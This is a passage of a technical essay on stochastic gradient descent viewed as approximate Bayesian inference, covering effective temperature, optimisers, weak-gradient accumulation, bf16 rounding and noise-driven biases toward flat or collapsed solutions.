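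Mandt and colleagues tested these results on three regression problems. They used linear regression to predict the quality of 4,898 wines from 11 features and a property of 45,730 protein structures from 8 features. They used logistic regression to classify 245,057 image samples as skin or not skin from 3 features. The covariance of the points that SGD visited agreed very well with the equation's prediction. How closely the distribution of those points matched the posterior depended heavily on the preconditioner. The table gives the divergence between the two in nats, where zero is a perfect match.

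| Method | Wine | Skin | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with the best single learning rate | 18.7 | 0.471 | 1000.9 |
| SGD with a separate rate for each parameter | 14.0 | 0.921 | 678.4 |
| SGD with the full preconditioner | 0.7 | 0.005 | 1.8 |
| Welling and Teh's sampler | 2.9 | 0.905 | 4.5 |

On the protein data, even the best single learning rate gives a distribution that differs from the posterior by about a thousand nats, in a model with only eight features. In theory, separate rates can't do worse than a single one, but they did on the skin data, presumably because the four assumptions hold only approximately. The tests support the covariance equation and show that ordinary SGD can be far from the posterior even at its best learning rate. Each problem has a single minimum, so the tests provide no evidence about why SGD reaches one solution rather than another.

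Mandt and colleagues also analysed the average of the parameters over many steps. Its covariance around the minimum is about A⁻¹CA⁻¹ divided by the total number of examples processed, regardless of the learning rate and batch size. Within a single valley, the average therefore keeps becoming more precise at the statistical rate after the latest parameters have stopped improving. If the model is correct, averages over windows of one pass through the data are approximately samples from the posterior. This requires SGD to settle in every direction within one pass, and it may be too slow in the flattest directions.

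Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, in *What is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, extend the analysis to landscapes with many minima and show that the long-run distribution resembles the Boltzmann distribution from physics, with the learning rate as the temperature. But the quantity that replaces the loss in the exponent depends on the statistics of the noise as well as on the loss. A region can therefore gain or lose probability depending on how noisy its gradients are, which is one way the equilibrium picture fails.

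### Momentum and the best batch size

Engineers often add momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Mandt and colleagues find that carrying over a fraction m multiplies the right side of the covariance equation by 1/(1 − m) and leaves it otherwise unchanged. The common setting m = 0.9 therefore raises the temperature tenfold at the same learning rate and reduces the effective sample size to a tenth.

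Smith and Le reached a similar result through what they call the noise scale,

g = η(n/B − 1) ≈ ηn/B,

with the same extra factor of 1/(1 − m) for momentum. Multiplying g by σ²/2 gives nT, the temperature as a multiple of the posterior's own. Smith and Le used g to predict how the best batch size should change with other settings. Too little noise would leave the network in sharp minima with little volume, and too much would keep it from reaching a low loss, so test accuracy should peak at some intermediate g.

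They trained a network with one layer of 800 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, at first using only 1,000 images. Test accuracy did peak at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate across a hundredfold range. Peak accuracy began to fall only at learning rates of about 3 and above, where the steps become too long for the continuous approximation to hold. The best batch size also grew roughly as 1/(1 − m), where m is the momentum, and in proportion to training set size above about 20,000 images.

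That last result matters for the accumulation of evidence because enlarging the batch in proportion to the dataset, at a fixed learning rate, makes 1/T grow in proportion to n as well. The equilibrium then gives more weight to loss differences as data accumulate, as Bayes' rule does, but only because an engineer has changed the batch size. These experiments can't show whether the best 1/T is close to n, since Smith and Le measured test accuracy and not the distribution of trained networks.

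Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025), in *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, also treat η/B as a temperature. They varied it together with the spread of the starting weights in networks with two hidden layers, and found three regimes: one in which the network learns well, one in which it gets stuck because its starting weights are too large, and one in which fluctuations prevent learning. This is further evidence that η/B controls the strength of the fluctuations, but it doesn't establish how strongly SGD favours weights with slightly lower loss.

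### How Adam changes the temperature

Adam, the basis of AdamW, is a form of preconditioned SGD, so Mandt and colleagues' equation gives its temperature if one ignores correlations between parameters. Near equilibrium, most of a batch gradient is noise, so the typical size by which Adam divides it is σ/√B. Adam's preconditioner for the parameter is then

H = η√B/σ.

Since ησ²/(2B) is the temperature of plain SGD, putting H in place of η gives

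T = Hσ²/(2B) = ησ/(2√B), or 1/T = 2√B/(ησ).

Momentum makes no difference here, because Adam averages recent gradients instead of adding them up.

Quadrupling the batch size cuts the temperature to a quarter under plain SGD, but only to half under Adam. In Mandt and colleagues' analysis, the best learning rates for individual parameters are proportional to 1/σ², which makes the temperature equal for all parameters. Adam's rates are proportional to 1/σ, so parameters with noisier gradients are still hotter, but in proportion to σ instead of the σ² of plain SGD.

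Adam can greatly enlarge small gradients. If σ is 3 × 10⁻⁵ and B is 1,000, it multiplies the gradient by about a million before applying the learning rate, so its temperature at a given η is about a million times that of plain SGD.

Each AdamW step adds noise with a variance of about η² to every parameter, and weight decay shrinks the parameter by a fraction ηγ. Where the loss is flat, these two effects balance at a variance of η/(2γ). Weight decay therefore acts as a prior with this variance for every parameter, however noisy its gradients are. With η = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, the prior's standard deviation is about 0.07.

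### Measurements in neural networks

A formula for T does not establish that a network has a temperature at all. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, looked for one without assuming its relation to the learning rate. They used the fact that e^(−L/T) is the distribution that minimises the free energy,

F = U − TS,

where U is the average loss and S is the entropy, a measure of how widely the parameters spread. A low temperature favours low loss, and a high one favours spread. If SGD minimises F, one can calculate the temperature as dU/dS, the extra loss per extra nat of entropy when the learning rate rises slightly.

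They trained convolutional networks to classify small photographs at many fixed learning rates, with a batch size of 128 and 1.6 million steps per run. In a network too small to fit all the training images, both loss and entropy settled at levels that rose with the learning rate, except at the lowest rates, where the runs were too short for them to settle. The temperature calculated from loss and entropy also rose steadily with the learning rate.

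A network with eight times as many channels, large enough to fit every image, behaved the same way at moderate learning rates. At low rates, its loss kept falling and its temperature decayed towards zero. Sadrtdinov and colleagues attribute this to gradient noise vanishing at a minimum that fits every example perfectly. The effective sample size then has no upper limit, and the noise no longer hides small differences in loss. This case may have little relevance to large language models, which Sadrtdinov and colleagues class as too small to memorise their training data.

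The measurement has two weaknesses. First, estimating entropy accurately in so many dimensions would take too many samples, so Sadrtdinov and colleagues used distances between 1,000 points along the path of SGD and assumed that this estimate tracks the true entropy. Second, they chose T so that the observed state has the lowest free energy, so they tested only whether a single steadily increasing function T(η) can do this across all learning rates. This test would not detect moderate departures from e^(−L/T).

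The second study concerns networks with normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network so that its output depends only on the direction of the parameter vector and not on its length r. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described...*, compare such networks to an ideal gas. They show that if the noise is equal in all directions, the stationary distribution over directions is e^(−L/T) with

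T = ησ²/(2Br²),

where σ² is the per-example variance at r = 1. Noise makes the vector longer and weight decay makes it shorter, much as heat expands a gas and pressure compresses it. When the two balance, the temperature is

T = √(ηγσ² / (2B(D − 1))).

In such a network, halving the learning rate lowers the equilibrium temperature by only 29%, because the vector also becomes shorter. If the weight decay γ is zero, the equations have no equilibrium, and the length r grows as the fourth root of the number of steps t while T falls as 1/√t. The effective sample size then grows as √t even though the learning rate is constant, so normalisation can make SGD gradually more sensitive to small loss differences.

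The ideal-gas study by Sadrtdinov and colleagues tested the theory on a scaled-down image classifier with 43,692 parameters, trained for a million steps at each setting. The length of the parameter vector matched the prediction except at large learning rates and strong weight decay. A relation between how entropy responds to the learning rate and how it responds to weight decay held to within about 3%. But σ² changed with the settings, and at the strongest weight decay, the temperature fell as the learning rate rose over part of its range.

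The noise in a real network also differs between directions, so the exponent contains an unknown function of the parameters instead of the loss. The close agreement therefore supports the predictions about length and overall spread, but does not show how the distribution divides between two particular solutions. Sadrtdinov and colleagues leave momentum and Adam to future work.

### Temperature and the noise floor

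The noise floor that *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* describes rises with η/B, as the temperature does, but in a large network the two differ by many orders of magnitude. The noise floor is the average excess loss near a minimum, and Mandt and colleagues' covariance equation gives its size directly:

½ Tr(AΣ) = η·Tr(C)/(4B) = D·T/2,

where T is the temperature averaged over all directions, η·Tr(C)/(2BD). Each of the D directions contributes T/2.

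Suppose plain SGD trains a network of 10⁹ parameters with equal noise in all directions, and that Tr(C) = 1, η = 10⁻³ and B = 10³. Then T is 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ nats, while the floor is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ nats, half a billion times higher. A loss difference of 10⁻¹² is far below the floor and even smaller than the random fluctuations of the loss around it, which are about 10⁻¹¹.

Yet the same difference equals 2,000 T. In equilibrium it multiplies the odds by e^2000, or about 10⁸⁶⁸, which would overturn any prior ratio mentioned so far except the vast ones between random and trained networks. If the valleys around A and B have the same shape, the floor raises the average loss in both by the same amount, so it cancels out of the comparison. To overturn a prior ratio of R, a loss difference has to exceed T·ln(R), which is only 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ nats for R = 10⁶.

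R can be very large, however, because small differences in shape multiply across directions. Near a minimum with curvatures a₁, a₂ and so on, the volume that SGD explores is proportional to the product of √(T/aᵢ) over all D directions. If the curvature around A is 1% higher than around B in every direction, B has 1.01^(D/2) times the volume, or about e^5,000,000. At this temperature, B's larger volume offsets a loss difference of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ nats, 2,500 times the actual difference between A and B, so SGD in equilibrium would almost always be at B.

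If one valley is e times as sharply curved as another in every direction, the difference in volume has the same effect as a loss difference of exactly D·T/2, the height of the noise floor. Loss differences below the floor can therefore be outweighed by large differences in shape across the whole network, but they can still determine which solution is favored when the volumes differ by a modest factor. The calculation assumes quadratic valleys; in flatter ones, the learning coefficient replaces D/2.

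With Adam at the same settings, each parameter has σ = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, so T is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats and the effective sample size is 2 × 10⁹ instead of 2 × 10¹⁵. A loss difference of 10⁻¹² multiplies the odds by only 1.002. The formula gives a noise floor of a quarter of a nat, but a real run would probably stay below that because the flattest directions take too long to reach equilibrium.

### The learning rate that would match Bayes' rule

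Erdil used the temperature formula to estimate what learning rate would make the training of a large language model equivalent to one Bayesian update on all its data. The estimate takes the gradient variance of each parameter on a single token (a word or part of a word) to be about 1/D, so that the total variance is about one. Setting 1/T equal to the number of training tokens n then gives

η ≈ 2DB/n.

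For a model with 10⁹ parameters, a batch of 10⁶ tokens and 10¹² training tokens, the formula gives a learning rate of 2,000. Developers typically use rates below 0.001. Erdil calls the formula a "pretty bad prediction" and suspects the picture leaves out something important.

The predicted learning rate is unrealistically high, and at a realistic rate the equilibrium would be colder than the posterior. With η = 0.001, the effective sample size would be 2 × 10¹⁸ tokens, two million times the dataset's size, and loss differences would count for far more than under Bayes' rule. Erdil guesses that a smaller learning rate means conditioning on the minimum loss, and that this is enough in practice, while larger rates make it hard for training to converge.

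But Erdil's formula is for plain SGD, and developers usually train language models with Adam or a relative of it. Under the same assumptions, Adam's temperature formula gives a matching rate of

η ≈ 2√(DB)/n,

or about 6 × 10⁻⁵ in this example, which is close to the rates in common use. Most of the gap may therefore come from the choice of optimiser. The agreement is fragile, because it depends on the guess that the total gradient variance per token is about one. If that variance were 10,000, the matching rate for plain SGD would be 0.2, still well above 0.001. For Adam it would be about 6 × 10⁻⁷, well below common rates, and in equilibrium a typical run would give loss differences less weight than Bayes' rule does.

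## How a gradient weaker than the noise adds up over training

The effective temperature describes where SGD settles if it runs long enough, but not how it gets there. On a single step, the slope towards a slightly better solution may be hundreds of times weaker than the gradient noise. It can still steer SGD because it pushes the same way at every step, while the noise keeps changing direction.

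### Drift against diffusion

Take one direction in parameter space along which the average loss falls with a constant slope g. The gradient on a single example has a standard deviation of σ along this direction, and each step averages B examples. After k steps, the slope has moved the parameter by

drift = ηgk.

The noise moves it by about ησ/√B per step. Independent random moves partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of steps:

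diffusion = ησ√(k/B).

The ratio of drift to diffusion is g√(kB)/σ. Since kB is the number of examples seen, drift overtakes diffusion after about

n = σ²/g²

examples. The learning rate cancels because it multiplies both distances, and the batch size matters only through the total number of examples.

Suppose the per-example gradient has mean g = 10⁻³ and standard deviation σ = 1, and the batch size is B = 100. The noise in one step is a hundred times larger than the drift. After 10,000 steps, or a million examples, the accumulated drift and noise are equal, and after 100 million examples the drift is ten times larger. Telling an average of 10⁻³ from zero takes about as many examples, because the standard error of an average is σ/√n. Adam doesn't change the count as long as its scaling of the parameter's updates stays steady, since it rescales drift and noise by the same factor.

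McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, measured the same ratio for whole gradients. Their "gradient noise scale" is the sum of the per-example variances over all parameters, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. It predicted the largest useful batch size to within an order of magnitude on eight tasks, ranging from recognising digits to playing the video game Dota 2. When batches are much smaller than the noise scale, each step is mostly noise, but many steps together move the network in the right direction. Merging their examples into one larger batch would do almost as well, but not better. This is good evidence that weak gradients add up in real networks, although it concerns the gradients that dominate ordinary training, not the tiny advantage of one solution over another.

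By the time drift equals diffusion, the parameter has drifted by ησ²/(gB). Multiplying this distance by the slope g shows that drift has lowered the loss by ησ²/B, which is twice the effective temperature T. Now suppose the slope runs all the way from solution B to solution A, and let δ be the total drop in loss along that path. If δ is far above T, the parameters drift to A. If δ is far below T, the noise scatters them along the entire path before the drift has any visible effect, and A ends up barely more likely than any other point on the path.

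### How curvature limits memory

A slope rarely stays constant for long. In a valley with curvature h, a small extra slope g moves the minimum by g/h, and the parameter settles around the new minimum instead of drifting forever. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes SGD in such a valley. The influence of an old step is multiplied by 1 − ηh at each new step, instead of by 1 − η as it was when SGD estimated an average. The parameter therefore depends mainly on about the last 1/(ηh) steps, or B/(ηh) examples.

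For the slope to show, this window has to contain at least σ²/g² examples. Rearranging that condition gives

g²/(2h) > ησ²/(2B) = T.

The left side is how much the loss falls by moving to the new minimum. At a constant learning rate and batch size, a shift is detectable from the latest parameters only if this reduction exceeds about T, however long training lasts.

The table shows the results for σ = 1, g = 10⁻³, η = 0.01 and B = 50, which give T = 10⁻⁴.

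| Curvature h | Examples remembered | Shift of the minimum | Spread caused by noise | Loss gained, as a multiple of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.005 | 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 50,000,000 | 10 | 1 | 50 |

The slope and the noise are the same in every row. SGD accumulates evidence for longest where the loss is flattest.

Weight decay limits how long past updates affect the weights, even where the loss has no curvature. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) shows that the weights of a network trained with AdamW are a moving average of past updates, with a window of about 1/(ηγ) steps, where η is the learning rate and γ is the weight decay. With η = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, the window is 10,000 steps. If each batch contains a million tokens and the tokens count as independent examples, the window covers 10¹⁰ examples, enough to detect a slope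 100,000 times weaker than the noise on a single token. *Straight to Zero* (2025) extends the calculation to changing learning rates. When the rate falls during training, later updates replace less of the average, so older updates keep more of their influence.

### Recovering finer differences

In the first row of the table, the shift is a tenth of the spread. Lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 5 × 10⁻⁵ would cut T two-hundredfold and lengthen the memory to a million examples, just enough to make the slope detectable. Raising the batch size two-hundredfold would do the same. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) supports this equivalence, finding that dividing the learning rate by 16 gave nearly the same loss curve as multiplying the batch size by 16.

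Averaging the parameters over many steps can also reveal the shift, without changing the learning rate. If the average covers n examples, and n is much larger than the memory window, its standard deviation is about σ/(h√n). The shift is g/h, so it equals the standard deviation after about σ²/g² examples, whatever the curvature h. Mandt and colleagues note that no method with access only to noisy gradients can converge faster than such an average.

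Hu and colleagues give an exact formula for a moving average that keeps a fraction β of its old value at each step. With β = 0.9999, averaging reduces the variance in the first row to about 1% of its original value, so the spread falls from 0.01 to 0.001, which is the size of the shift. This moving average is as precise as an ordinary average over about 20,000 steps, or a million examples.

Averaging doesn't change the path that SGD takes, so it can't move a run from one valley to another. Hu and colleagues also prove that it can leave a permanent error if the valley is lopsided, because noise carries the parameters further up the gentler side, so their average lies off the minimum. Experimental results differ on whether averaging can replace a falling learning rate. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Pretraining*, reached comparable losses with averaging in language models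 of 150 and 300 million parameters, while *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) found averaging alone consistently worse across a suite of training tasks.

Slow progress of this kind can be invisible in the loss curve. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) compares the loss landscape to a river that runs gently downhill between steep banks. At a high learning rate, the parameters bounce between the banks and the loss stays high, but they keep moving downstream. When the learning rate drops, the bouncing dies down and the progress appears in the loss. Noise in the steep directions therefore raises the loss without cancelling the drift in the flat one, which weakens the argument in *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* that SGD can't detect differences below the noise floor.

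### The need for a downhill path

All these calculations assume that the slope points from B towards A along the whole route. If a ridge separates them, the slope on B's side points back to B, and more examples make SGD move in that direction more reliably. SGD then needs a large random excursion to cross the ridge, and a small advantage at A does not help it climb B's side.

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, proved results for a family of problems where the task is to find an unknown direction in N dimensions. The average loss depends only on m, the correlation between the parameters and that direction, and it keeps falling as m rises from 0 to 1. A random start has an m of about 1/√N, where the loss can be almost flat.

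How flat the loss is near m = 0 depends on what Ben Arous and colleagues call the information exponent, written here as p. The loss there falls in proportion to mᵖ, so its slope at a random start is about N^(−(p−1)/2). The noise along the right direction is about one, so the formula σ²/g² predicts that SGD needs about N^(p−1) examples to leave the flat region. They prove this estimate, up to logarithmic factors, when p is two or more. They also prove a lower bound, showing that the correlation stays near zero with too few examples.

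With N = 1,000 and p = 3, the search takes on the order of a million examples, and the rest of the descent takes a number roughly proportional to N. Nearly all the data are therefore used while the network hardly seems to learn, but it would never reach the steep part of the descent without them.

### Learning parities

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied a harder case. The network receives strings of n random bits and has to output whether the number of ones among s particular bits is even or odd, without being given the positions of those bits. Even a guess that uses all but one of the right bits does no better than chance.

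With n = 30 and s = 4, an exact Bayesian could usually identify the right set of bits from about 20 examples. There are 27,405 possible sets, and each example rules out about half of the wrong ones that remain.

SGD is much slower, but it does find the solution. Barak and colleagues trained fifteen network configurations with n up to 30, s up to 4 and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. For every combination, there was at least one learning rate at which SGD solved the problem within 100,000 steps in at least 20% of runs. In most networks, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose abruptly.

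The experiments are evidence against explaining the long plateau as a random search that eventually gets lucky. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million runs did. The time to success depended mostly on the starting weights, not on which examples were used in training. Barak and colleagues also found that the largest change in any weight since the start grew gradually while the loss and accuracy barely moved.

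They explain this with a small difference in the average gradient. For a single neuron whose weights all start out equal, the gradients on relevant and irrelevant bits differ by about n^(−(s−1)/2). Detecting a difference of that size takes roughly n^(s−1) examples, which is again σ²/g². For n = 30 and s = 4, that is about 27,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. Their proof for ordinary two-layer networks requires very large batches and specially chosen starting weights, so it doesn't cover the runs that succeeded with a batch size of one.

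SGD can therefore accumulate evidence steadily and still need over a thousand times as many examples as Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule uses each example to update the probability of every hypothesis, whereas the gradient near the starting point carries only a weak signal about which hypothesis is right.

### What precise gradients make possible

How much a gradient can convey also depends on how precisely the computer calculates it. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out the limits for a version of SGD in which each entry of the batch gradient lies between −1 and 1 and the computer rounds each entry to a multiple of some number ρ. They compared SGD with two kinds of learner. One can use individual examples in any way. The other, a statistical-query learner, can only obtain the average of a chosen quantity over all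 the data, with an error of up to τ.

If the batch size B times the gradient rounding error ρ is below 1/8, SGD on a network designed for the purpose can match any learner that works from examples. The proof uses the fact that averaging the answers to a yes-or-no question over B examples always gives a multiple of 1/B. When the rounding is finer than 1/B, SGD can recover the exact number of yes answers, and a series of such questions lets it reconstruct a single example bit by bit. Exact Bayesian updating over a finite list of hypotheses also learns from examples, so SGD on a suitable network could in principle imitate it. If the computation is efficient, the network can also be of manageable size.

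If Bρ² is instead larger than a multiple of the logarithm of the problem's size, SGD can do no more than a statistical-query learner. The average over such a large batch is so close to the average over all the data that rounding removes the remaining influence of individual examples. This restriction matters for parities, because an ordinary algorithm can solve noiseless ones efficiently from a modest number of examples, while a statistical-query learner needs on the order of nˢ queries. Abbe and colleagues leave open what happens between the two conditions.

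Their last result is that, at any batch size, SGD can answer a statistical query to within τ using about 1/τ² examples, as long as it rounds gradients to τ/16 or finer. Comparing drift with diffusion gives the same count for a signal of size τ and noise of size one, so gradient noise alone sets no lower limit on the signals that SGD can use. But the theorems show what SGD can do in networks built by hand, with starting weights that in effect contain a program, so they are little guide to what it does in an ordinary network.

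### Rounding as a hard floor

Noise averages out over many steps, but rounding error may not. Engineers often store weights in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format that keeps about two or three significant decimal digits. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) explains how this format can erase small updates. The gap between a weight w and the next bf16 number is between |w|/256 and |w|/128. With rounding to the nearest number, an update smaller than half the gap leaves the weight unchanged. For example, an update of 10⁻⁵ can't change a weight larger than about 0.004. Even a million such updates in the same direction would leave it unchanged, because each is rounded away before the next is added.

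The floor applies to the whole update, including the noise. A weak slope can still have an effect if the noise is large enough to carry some updates past the halfway point, because the slope makes crossings in one direction slightly more common. If the noise is also too small, the slope has no effect.

Singh measured the effect of this rounding in models that control robots. In 9 of 12 open codebases, a default or documented recipe stored trainable weights in bf16 without keeping a more precise copy. For one model, π0.5, this erased at least 96.7% of the updates to bf16 weights at every check. The model succeeded on 89.0% of simulated tasks, against 97.7% with a 32-bit copy. At a tenth of the learning rate, the success rates were 5.1% and 80.9%. The lower learning rate pushed more updates below the rounding threshold, when it should have made SGD sensitive to finer differences. The training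 loss still fell, so it was a poor indicator of the problem.

The usual remedy is to keep a 32-bit "master" copy of the weights for the optimiser and use bf16 only for the network's calculations. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes this as the standard set-up for the later training of language models. Updates that are individually too small to change a bf16 weight add up in the master copy until their total changes the rounded bf16 value. The master copy can also lose updates, but for a weight of 0.02 it loses only those below about 10⁻⁹.

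In reinforcement learning, a bf16 copy of the model usually generates the outputs from which the master copy learns, and small updates to the master copy can still be late to reach the bf16 copy. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) found that in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, only 0.4–0.5% of the bf16 copy's weights changed at each step, so the copy lagged 50 to 150 steps behind. In one test on logic puzzles, a single update raised an unrounded model's accuracy from 17% to 84%, while the bf16 version was still at 19% after three updates.

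Stochastic rounding removes the floor by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. If an update covers 1% of the gap between two numbers, the weight moves by the full gap 1% of the time. The slope then adds up correctly on average, but with extra noise. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. If the updates are around 10⁻⁶ and there is no master copy, stochastic rounding makes their variance about 120 times larger, so detecting a weak slope takes about 120 times as many examples. With updates of 10⁻⁴, this increase almost disappears.

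Stochastic rounding works well in practice. *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training* (2025) reports that bf16 training with stochastic rounding can outperform the usual combination of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers in language models with up to 7 billion parameters. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that ordinary rounding raises the best learning rate, and that stochastic rounding brings it back to the 32-bit level. Gao and Gao applied stochastic rounding, or a related method that carries each rounding error forward, to the copy that generates outputs, and also computed the training loss on that copy. This did better than ordinary rounding in 18 of 25 matched pairs of runs, about equally well in 6 and worse in 1.

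*Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) compared bf16 with FP16, a 16-bit format whose numbers are eight times closer together at typical weight sizes. After the first round of reinforcement learning, 9.21% of the weights had changed in FP16 but only 1.16% in bf16. Stochastic rounding closed the resulting gap in learning speed. Even without it, the bf16 models usually caught up later in training, which is consistent with rounding mostly delaying the updates instead of destroying them.

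## Where the equilibrium picture of SGD fails

If a ridge separates B from A, the equilibrium odds, e^(δ/T)/R, describe the outcome only if the noise acts like heat and training lasts long enough for many crossings of the ridge. Thermal noise is equally strong in all directions and at all places, whereas gradient noise varies with both and vanishes in a few places. This variation can have more influence than the difference in loss on which solution SGD reaches.

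### Noise that differs between directions

Consider a valley with curvature aᵢ and per-example noise variance σᵢ² along direction i. The covariance equation of Mandt and colleagues, which rests on four assumptions about a single minimum, gives the stationary distribution

p(θ) ∝ e^(−2BΦ/η), with Φ = ½ · Σ aᵢθᵢ²/σᵢ².

Here Φ replaces the loss. It divides each direction's loss by the noise in that direction, so errors in noisy directions count for less.

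Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) extend this idea beyond a single valley in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*. They show that, under an assumption borrowed from thermodynamics, SGD minimises the average of a potential Φ minus an entropy term. The potential matches the loss only if the noise is the same in all directions. Otherwise, SGD performs a kind of Bayesian inference with a flat prior, but for a different loss from the one the engineer chose.

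The measured noise was very unequal across directions. In several small image classifiers, only 0.3% to 2% of directions had noise above the level of numerical error. In the other directions the temperature is close to zero, so SGD hardly wanders along them and has little chance to explore the volume they contribute.

When the directions of strong noise don't line up with those of high curvature, the parameters also tend to circulate around the minimum. Chaudhari and Soatto looked for such loops by training a small network on 7 × 7-pixel digits for 100,000 passes through the data. The weights oscillated slowly and stayed correlated over long periods. Slow drift along flat directions could also produce long correlations, so this is only weak evidence of loops. In their two-dimensional example, the parameters settle into a cycle around a saddle point between two minima. But they added a rotating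 force by hand, and no loss function has such a force as its gradient, so the example gives little indication of how often real networks behave this way.

### Sharp valleys are hotter

Gradient noise also varies across the loss surface. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, compared the noise covariance of a small digit classifier with its Hessian, the matrix of curvatures. Near a minimum, the covariance of the batch gradient was close to the Hessian divided by the batch size B, with a correlation of up to 0.999 between their entries. With learning rate η, the temperature along a direction of curvature a is then about ηa/(2B), so it is higher in sharp valleys than in flat ones.

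This changes how long SGD stays in a valley. If the noise is equal everywhere, the average time to escape over a barrier of height ΔL is proportional to e^(ΔL/T), and the curvature of the valley enters only through a modest factor in front. For noise that follows the Hessian, Xie and colleagues derive an escape time proportional to

exp[(2BΔL/η) · (s/a + (1 − s)/b)],

where a is the curvature at the minimum in the direction of escape, b is the size of the downward curvature at the top of the barrier, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path. The curvature of the valley is now inside the exponent.

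Suppose two valleys both lie 0.01 nats below the ridge between them, with curvatures of 1 and 2 in the direction of escape. With η = 0.01, B = 50 and s = ½, SGD stays about e^25, or 7 × 10^10, times longer in the flatter valley. If the noise were equal in both valleys, it would stay only 1.4 times longer. For SGD to stay equally long in the sharper valley when b is 1, that valley's loss would have to be lower by about 0.0033 nats, a third of the original barrier. With equal noise and σ² = 1, 0.000035 nats would be enough.

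Xie and colleagues tested the formula on small networks trained on four datasets, with 100 escapes at each setting. The logarithm of the escape rate changed with the learning rate, batch size and sharpness as the formula predicts. However, they varied sharpness by multiplying every parameter by √k inside the loss function. For plain SGD, this is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by k, so the sharpness test provides no evidence beyond the learning-rate test. The experiments are good evidence that escape times are exponential, but weaker evidence for the size of SGD's bias toward flat valleys.

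### Drift along a zero-loss surface

Networks with more parameters than necessary often have surfaces of solutions that fit every training example. On such a surface, the gradient and its ordinary noise both vanish, so SGD stops. It keeps moving if the engineer adds fresh random errors to the training labels at each step, which is called label noise.

A loss with two parameters shows what happens:

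L(x, y) = ½ · h(y) · x².

Every point with x = 0 has zero loss, and h(y) is the curvature of the valley at position y along its floor. Noise makes x bounce around zero with variance v. The average loss at position y is then ½h(y)v. Its slope along the floor is ½h′(y)v, so y drifts towards the flatter part of the valley. Since v is proportional to η, each step moves y by an amount of order η².

*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019) describes this mechanism in neural networks. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) follows the drift for about 1/η² steps, or about a million at a learning rate η of 0.001, which is long enough for the parameters to move a substantial distance. It proves that label noise drives SGD to reduce the sum of the curvatures.

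The result differs from Bayes' rule, although both favour flat solutions. If the noise were equal in all directions, y would spread along the floor with a density proportional to 1/√h(y). A point with a quarter of the curvature would then be twice as likely, which matches the Bayesian weighting by volume. But label noise has almost no component along the floor, so y hardly spreads and slides towards lower curvature. A modest difference in volume can therefore make it almost certain where y ends up.

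The drift can help a network learn. Li and colleagues study a linear model that has more parameters than it needs and d inputs, only κ of which matter. SGD with label noise needs a number of examples proportional to κ·ln(d), while gradient descent from the large starting weights they consider needs a number proportional to d. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) tests image classifiers that initially fit all the training images but do poorly on new ones. Ordinary SGD would stay where it started. With a 20% chance of changing each label, SGD moved to flatter solutions and reached test accuracy within 1% of normal training, even from a deliberately bad start.

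Large language models don't reach zero loss, so these theorems don't apply to them directly. A similar drift is still plausible, because the next word in a text is partly unpredictable, which keeps the gradients noisy much as random labels do. In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) suggests that when the noise is equal in all directions, the motion may lead towards the most degenerate parts of the surface, but he doesn't prove that SGD converges to the limit he describes.

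### Collapse onto simpler networks

Noise can even hold SGD at a solution with a higher loss than nearby solutions. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) begins with sets of parameters that SGD can't leave. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, and its activation function gives zero for an input of zero, then the gradient on those weights is zero for every example, so no batch can change them. Similarly, two identical neurons in one layer receive identical gradients and stay identical.

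Near such a set, the slope and the noise both shrink in proportion to the distance θ from it:

dθ = μθ dt + ζθ dW,

where μ is the strength of the push away from the set and ζ that of the noise. Random changes in proportion to θ make it smaller on a typical run. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original value. The logarithm of θ therefore drifts at a rate of μ − ζ²/2 and not μ. If ζ² is greater than 2μ, θ shrinks towards zero even though moving away from zero would lower the loss.

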